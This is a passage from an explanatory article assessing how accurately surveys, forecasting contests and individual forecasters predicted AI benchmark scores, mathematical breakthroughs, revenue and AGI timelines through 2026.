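| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
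| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |

AI had already done some of these tasks when the survey went out. The AI system Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 panel gave 2027 as its date for poker. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander therefore looked separately at five tasks that AI first achieved with ChatGPT, about three months after the survey closed. The panel had expected them to take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

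The respondents may also have had a stricter standard than the people who graded them. Alexander relied on three judges to decide what ChatGPT had achieved, and a researcher who wanted reliably good answers might have disagreed with them. He also counts transcribing speech as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel but not when he grades the 2022 panel. Resolving these problems could remove a few of the nine misses, but it wouldn't explain why all nine were in the same direction.

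Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years rather than a calendar date. A researcher who thinks a task is hard but feasible might say "about six years" whenever they are asked. If the task takes until 2023, that answer is about one year too early when given in 2016 and about five years too late when given in 2022. To test this, he measured how far the panel's dates moved between the two surveys. Respondents with fixed dates in mind would have kept them unless they had learned something new, while those who always gave the same number of years would have moved their dates six years later. The median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The average shift was only about one year, because the panel brought forward three distant tasks by 14 to 29 years, including proving publishable theorems and winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

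This weakens the case for trusting the panel because of its 2016 score. Levermore took that score as a small reason to give the experts' long-range dates more weight, but warned that accuracy over five years may not carry over to forty years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, because its usual waiting time happened to match the pace of AI progress in those years.

The 2023 survey also included newer tasks. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able, by 2028 and without human help, to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model. Until 2028 ends, no one can show that these dates were too early.

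### Unsolved mathematics

The largest known miss in these surveys concerns mathematics. The 2016 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top journal by 2066, and the 2022 panel expected this by 2037. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. VentureBeat reported that respondents expected a solution in 27 years, or about 2050. In the December 2024 survey the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

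Between 2023 and 2024, researchers moved this date slightly further away while they brought HLMI five years closer. In 2024 they expected machines to do every task better than human workers in 2042, but to need another twelve years to solve one famous problem. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still fail at the hardest problems. But they are hard to fit into one picture of the future, and different people may have given them.

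Other forecasters did little better. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Yet he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. He says he expected AI to take longer to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, and expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new ideas.

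Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Schmidt appears to have been right. However, one success is weak evidence of skill, because many people make bold predictions about AI and some will be right by luck.

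#### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof by an internal AI system. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, and the proof shows that it can. OpenAI released a written version and another in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

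Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is technically correct but have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In late November, HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* still described it as apparently correct but not fully vetted.

This was also the Millennium problem that people were closest to solving. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone agreed it would be solved next. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on it too. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster publicly described their progress, which included three related results with proofs checked in Lean, according to the mathematics and computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). A forecaster who had followed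 this work would have had good reason to expect a solution well before 2054, with or without AI.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had no such expectation about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Many experts spent little time on it because they saw no way to begin. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He chose the general approach, and Claude made advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. The proof was a Lean library of about 17 million lines.

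A Lean check establishes that each step in a proof follows from the ones before, but people must still confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, did this within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent proof checkers and certified both the statement and the proof. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

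The Riemann proof therefore has stronger public verification than the Navier–Stokes proof, although it came later. But no one, including Alpöge, fully understands it yet. According to Zvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, which is still far longer than most proofs people read.

Todd also says that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026. That number comes from OpenAI's own claims, so it is much less certain than the Riemann result.

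#### How the forecasts would resolve

The surveyed researchers' median forecast in December 2024 put a solution about 30 years away. If either Millennium proof stands, the solution came in less than two years, about 28 years earlier than forecast. The median doesn't show how surprised the researchers should be, because some of them may have given an early solution a fair chance. But it is hard to attribute an error this large to how they interpreted the question.

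Todd's score depends on what counts as a solution. If a proof only has to pass independent formal checks, the Riemann proof counts, and his 7% forecast gets a penalty of 0.86. If the Clay Institute must award its prize, the answer will be no, and his penalty will be 0.005. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, so it could not pay for either proof before the second half of 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude can win. He told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

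## How well have forecasters predicted test scores for a named year?

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for dispute about the outcome, because it is a published number, usually available within a few years. Since 2021, four exercises have collected such forecasts from different groups. Most median forecasts underestimated progress, a few of them extremely, but respondents to one survey came close on several benchmarks.

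### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's group ran its contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people entered forecasts in August and September 2021.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
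| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too slow |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (deliberately distorted images) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |

Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH in 2022. They expected progress to speed up after that, with scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI came within two points of the 52% forecast in 2022.

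The forecasters had some reason to expect slow progress. The researchers who created MATH had written that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. But a commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that scores on another benchmark, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. Researchers had also tested very few models on MATH by 2021, so the commenter thought, admittedly in hindsight, that forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance.

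Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were not trying very hard. The prize money came to about $20 per person per question. The software's limit on the width of a forecast may also explain part of the MMLU miss. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that, without that limit, his own 90% interval would have contained the result.

Neither excuse applies to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Steinhardt paid it about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, using software without the limit. In June 2022, AI reached a score that the group had given only about a 25% chance of being exceeded in 2026.

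#### The 2023 round

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, which he later compared with other people's in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best scores by the deadline were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so his median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU.

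Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, had similar distributions on the same date, and its crowd also expected slightly more progress than Steinhardt did. The crowd's median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, with the middle half of the distribution running from 70.7% to 79.5%. The result was just below that range, so the crowd overestimated progress on the same benchmark where Hypermind's forecasters had greatly underestimated it a year earlier.

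Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH in the second round but badly on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast was 72.5% when Steinhardt published his own forecasts, and he called it too low. He estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The forecasters had another month to take this into account, but the actual score still fell far outside their distribution.

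Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the 2022 tournament described in the first section, the superforecasters in that tournament, and Hypermind's forecasters. The ranking is tentative because it rests on two benchmarks and Steinhardt was judging a contest he had entered. The tournament's organisers had also asked about 2024, not 2023, so he had no results to check the experts' or superforecasters' forecasts against.

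He used the Metaculus crowd's August 2023 forecast for 2024 as a substitute. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. A forecaster gives only a 5% chance to a result above her own 95th percentile, so Metaculus users thought both groups' forecasts were too low, especially the superforecasters'.

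The rules about tools could also have changed the result. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Someone who had helped collect the human scores objected that the people had worked without calculators, and that a short script can solve many contest problems by trying every possibility. Readers disagreed about whether the wording of Metaculus's question excluded such a system. If the system counted, AI had already passed the experts' median forecast of 80% for 2024.

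### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

Many of them therefore knew about the first surprise on MATH. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate future progress. In the first stage, however, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score AI had just reached. Steinhardt suspects that some of them ran out of time to respond to the news. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final stage, but these were still too low.

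| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The three benchmark figures appear to be the probabilities that each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50%, not 100%, because results should fall above and below the forecaster's median equally often. The experts averaged 30%, which means they expected moderately slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters averaged 12%, a much larger error in the same direction. Both groups forecast the Olympiad result poorly.

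The superforecasters' skill at other subjects did not fully carry over to AI. Over the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group.

Discussion may even have made one forecast worse. The experts and superforecasters both ended up expecting the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a comment on that post, the experts began with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them during the tournament.

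### The AI Digest survey for the end of 2025

The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey were a very different group. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Nine in ten respondents expected HLMI by 2040, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety but not among AI researchers as a whole. A few respondents were well-known forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third.

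The respondents answered around the end of 2024. Epoch AI published the results and the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the right answer.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
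| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

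Across the five benchmarks, respondents' 80% intervals contained the result about 81% of the time, which is close to perfect calibration. However, fewer than two in five respondents gave an interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also appears to have calculated the OSWorld figure before correcting that benchmark's result.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on next year's scores therefore did little to show which group had the better long-range view.

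#### The near hits

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined answers that were too low with answers that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Respondents who answered before the announcement had not anticipated this jump, and their median was about 30% below the eventual result. Those who answered afterwards expected more further progress than occurred, and their median was about 10% above the result.

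The figures for the start and end of the year also came from different evaluators. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was only 18.7%, so a consistent measurement would probably show more progress during 2025. Even so, an Epoch AI analyst's forecast from May 2025 was too high, as he expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by December.

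On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code an AI system starts with and 1 is the level human experts reached. The final score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Nobody had run Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher, so the forecast of 1.1 may have been somewhat too low. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum, which suggests they had not looked closely at the test.

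#### The clear misses

Respondents were furthest off on Cybench, where AI scores rose by 47 points and the median forecast was a rise of 27. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract scrutiny, so their error was partly about what companies would report.

The respondents also underestimated progress on OSWorld, but that result is harder to interpret. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about 10% of tasks depend on live data from the web, so the test used in December differed somewhat from the one for which the respondents had forecast scores.

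SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI's analyst doubted that faulty problems explained the miss, because he put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but later evidence makes that explanation more plausible. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The median forecast of 88% may have been nearly impossible to reach without luck or prior exposure to the answers.

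#### Revenue

Of the forecasts that underestimated progress, the revenue forecast had the largest error relative to the result. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, which would bring $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

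Respondents could also have confused annualized revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, with total revenue for 2025. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full-year total, and the rest were vague. Confusion may therefore explain some low answers but probably not the median.

These respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone, yet their forecast for AI revenue was about half the actual figure. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, expecting far more Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem than actually did.

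### The LEAP panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. They answer new questions every month, as do groups of superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP is therefore much closer to a cross-section of expert opinion than the AI Digest survey.

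Many of the panel's questions are about the end of 2026 or 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts and his own with results up to October 2026.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 23% | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
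| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters; OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (leading AI companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% | Not stated | 5.7% |

#### FrontierMath

Murphy and colleagues reported that experts' median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 was 75%, while the public's was 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd's figures, AI had passed 90% by September 2026.

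Todd forecast 97% by 2030, and he says that AI reached 94% more than three years early. This slightly overstates his error, because 94% is still below 97%. But his forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was far too low, since the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, a few months after he joined the panel.

The problems also changed between those two scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. When an official answer is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly loses the mark. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% may therefore come from these corrections, although they are unlikely to explain all of it.

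#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP asked experts to forecast AI scores on the hardest category of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 forecast a score of 14% for the end of 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

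Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of 2025, while the Institute's figure is 33%. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, because the benchmark's organisers replace the problems regularly and the Institute's figure is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. That set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. A difference of three problems could therefore account for the disagreement.

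The small set of problems also makes the experts' miss look worse than it was. According to a comment under the Institute's article, each of the four best models had solved just one problem when the panel received the question, and together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems by the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was still too low. The Institute says that the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later systems score less on newer problems, so luck in which problems are included can raise the final answer but not lower it.

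A quarter of the superforecasters expected faster progress, to at least 60% by 2030. Such disagreement is common on the panel, but the median forecast does not show it. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

#### Time horizon, revenue and use at work

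Todd did better on the 80% time horizon. Most forecasters expected it to reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured a horizon of that length in April. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and considers this on track. METR may have trouble confirming the final value because the best models are approaching the limits of what its tasks can measure.

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion five months early. Even *AI 2027*, which describes unusually fast progress, forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion on an annualized basis. Todd thinks that only his own median forecast, $225 billion, may prove too high. Later that month, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that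 OpenAI had almost reached $70 billion. That would give the two companies roughly $135 billion together, so reaching Todd's figure would require very rapid growth in the last three months of the year, unless other companies add a great deal to the total.

The forecast for AI use at work was too low partly because the panel was given a poor starting figure. The panel forecast a share of working hours, though Todd describes it as a share of work tasks. Murphy and colleagues explain that they showed respondents an estimate of 2% from an early version of a paper. The later version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. Respondents who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore thought they were predicting a doubling, but their forecast was slightly below the revised midpoint for the year before.

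Todd found that the results fell inside his intervals for three of his formal forecasts and outside them for two, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also reviewed the less formal expectations in his March 2025 article about AGI, and judged that about three were on track and three or four were too slow. He scored himself and chose which statements to treat as forecasts, but self-interest probably did not affect his conclusion much, because it is unflattering.

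The AI Digest has run another survey, of forecasts for the end of 2026. It should allow a better comparison, because the same organisation recruited the respondents and the questions will resolve on a single date.

### Steady underestimation, or a good year in between?

One way to compare these exercises is by the share of the actual gain that the median forecast predicted. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 5.8 points by June 2022, and they rose by 43.4, so the forecast predicted about 13% of the gain. On MMLU, where the best score started at 44%, it predicted about 56% of the gain. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast predicted 57% of the gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, more than 90% on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and more than the full gain on SWE-bench Verified.

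By this measure the forecasts for 2025 were much better than those for 2022, although four of the five median benchmark forecasts were still too low. This improvement does not show that forecasters in general had learned to predict AI by then. LEAP's experts forecast FrontierMath scores later than the AI Digest's respondents did, with more evidence available, yet most of them expected a lower score at the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had expected for the end of 2025.

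The 2022 forecasts show a similar split. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were about right for the following year, while Hypermind's forecasters expected far too little progress on MMLU and the tournament's superforecasters expected too little on every AI benchmark. In both periods, accuracy depended heavily on who made the forecasts. The groups that did well were mostly people who followed AI closely and chose to forecast it, though such groups are easier to identify after the results are in.

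The tendency to underestimate progress may also be fairly recent. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that had resolved by July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. The large underestimates began when language models improved rapidly on mathematics and exams. The image benchmark in Steinhardt's contest did not follow this pattern.

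LEAP's record will probably look less one-sided as more of its questions close, because forecasts that underestimate progress tend to be proven wrong sooner than those that overestimate it. For example, nobody can show that Todd's revenue forecast was too high until the end of December.

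## How have expected dates for general AI moved since 2020?

Forecasters often publish new dates for the arrival of general AI, which show how their expectations have changed even though nobody can score the forecasts yet. Most of these dates have moved much closer since 2020. In AI Impacts' surveys, for example, researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The movement has not been steady, however. In 2025, some well-known forecasters moved their dates later, then moved them earlier again within months.

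### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus has asked the public about two kinds of general AI since 2020. A "weakly general" system must pass four tests, including a written conversation in which it passes for human, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and an old video game. The "first general" AI must pass harder tests, in which it has to pass for human for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it, score highly on exams in many subjects, write difficult programs, and assemble a model car.

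In 2020 the crowd thought the first general AI was roughly 50 years away. By late 2022 its median date was about 2040, and by early 2025 it was about 2031. The date for weakly general AI moved even more suddenly, from the early 2040s to around 2030 within weeks in spring 2022, when Google and DeepMind announced several impressive models.

Since then the dates have moved later. In August 2025 the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The date moved 16 months later in 11 months, so the expected wait grew from 20 months to 25. The median for the first general AI was October 2032 as of July 2026, somewhat later than in early 2025.

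Scores on hard benchmarks rose quickly over the same months, so a slowdown in AI is an unlikely explanation for the change. Flaws in Metaculus's criteria probably explain part of it, since a system counts only if somebody puts it through tests that few people still use. A median date can also move later just because time passes. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that the event will happen within a year, and it doesn't, she must drop that 25% and scale up the probabilities of later dates proportionally. Her new median is the date that used to be her 62.5th percentile, even if she has learned nothing else.

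### Cotra's dates and the expert panel's

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra circulated a draft report for Open Philanthropy on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up. She then projected when a company could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median estimate was about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

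In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and more than doubled her probability for 2036, to 35%. She did so partly because deep learning had kept improving without running into an obvious barrier, sometimes faster than she expected. She also now thought companies might train a sufficiently capable system on short tasks, which takes far less computation than training it on long ones. Finally, she had begun to think a less capable system might be enough, if it could do most AI research and so help build whatever was missing. Some of her ten-year shift therefore came from changing which system she was forecasting rather than from news about AI.

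In a published conversation in November 2023, three people who followed the field closely estimated how long it would take to develop AI that could do 99% of remote jobs. Cotra said about 13 years, Daniel Kokotajlo said four, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40.

Experts outside this circle mostly expect a longer wait. In spring 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050, and the superforecasters gave 2047. The Institute's definition of AGI is demanding, but Cotra's 2020 median for an event as large as the Industrial Revolution was also about 2050, an estimate she abandoned in 2022.

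### What Kokotajlo expected of 2026

Kokotajlo's forecasts show in more detail why dates move, because he has published them for longer than most people and his team explains its revisions. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He had meant to continue until AGI but lost his nerve.

The essay made his reputation. His team acknowledges on the website of its later scenario, *AI 2027*, that the essay got much wrong, but credits it with predicting several developments, including models that reason in written steps, training runs that cost $100 million, and sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips. The team chose these examples itself, so the list is not an independent assessment.

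Kokotajlo also predicted some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. In November 2022, about three years earlier, Meta announced a system that ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to have split much of the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but this has happened far less than he described.

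### *AI 2027*: a most likely year, not a median

*AI 2027* continues the story that Kokotajlo had broken off. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median estimate for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that was the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Many readers mistook the title for the date by which the team expected AGI.

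The difference between a most likely year and a median can be large. A forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 47% over later decades. Her most likely year would be 2027 and her median 2029, and she would give AGI only a 28% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

Other contributors expected a longer wait than Kokotajlo did. FutureSearch, which helped produce the scenario's timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, had a personal median of 2030 for that milestone, although the team's model gave December 2028. In January 2026 the team complained that the press had misrepresented its forecasts. The team said it had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, according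 to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

#### How closely events followed the story

The team grades its own scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the scenario's pace on each quantity for which *AI 2027* gives figures, then combining the results into a single percentage. When it graded the predictions for 2025, it found that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it raised the figure to between 70% and 90%.

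The two grades are not strictly comparable, so the higher one doesn't prove that progress had sped up. By August the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. It had also begun to estimate separately how much AI was speeding up software research inside companies and how much publicly available models were speeding it up.

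The predictions behind the single percentage also varied widely in accuracy. The team's worst error was overestimating public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, though the team suspects that the survey was a poor measure. The story also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority in mid-2026, but the team thinks it would have heard by now if that had happened. In the story, the leading American company can also defend itself against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, a standard that the team thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has met. The story was more accurate about Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the best American ones. The actual gap appears to be about seven months.

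Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly 70% above the scenario's figure for the largest AI company. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes one cause. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold each year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Their combined revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026.

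### From later to earlier, December 2025 to August 2026

After *AI 2027*, the team built a new forecasting model and began publishing regular updates. Most updates give dates for an "Automated Coder", a milestone reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
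|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automatic |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

#### The move to later dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had. AI can speed up AI research before it can do all of the work, which would bring every later milestone forward. Much of the change in the forecast came from the team's decision that its earlier model had exaggerated this effect. The revision was therefore mainly a correction to the model rather than a reaction to disappointing AI systems.

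#### The move back in April

Within about three months the team had reversed part of this change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had progressed faster than they expected. METR had published an improved version of its time horizon measurements, and the newest models continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo's estimate of how long the horizon takes to double fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's fell to 4.5.

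Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months, a third of his total shift. He based the change on his impression of one model rather than on a measurement.

This step is the weakest part of any forecast based on time horizons. Second Thoughts' 2025 article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study offered little evidence about when AGI would arrive, except that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. By August the team had made a similar concession. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether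 any finite one does.

#### Two new methods in August

The team therefore looked for measures with a clearer finishing line, and preferred one it calls coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The simplest version of the method assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate, and calculates when it will reach the level of an Automated Coder:

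months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(final uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a final uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the excess over 1. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, and the evidence on that is conflicting. The table changes only the uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two numbers.

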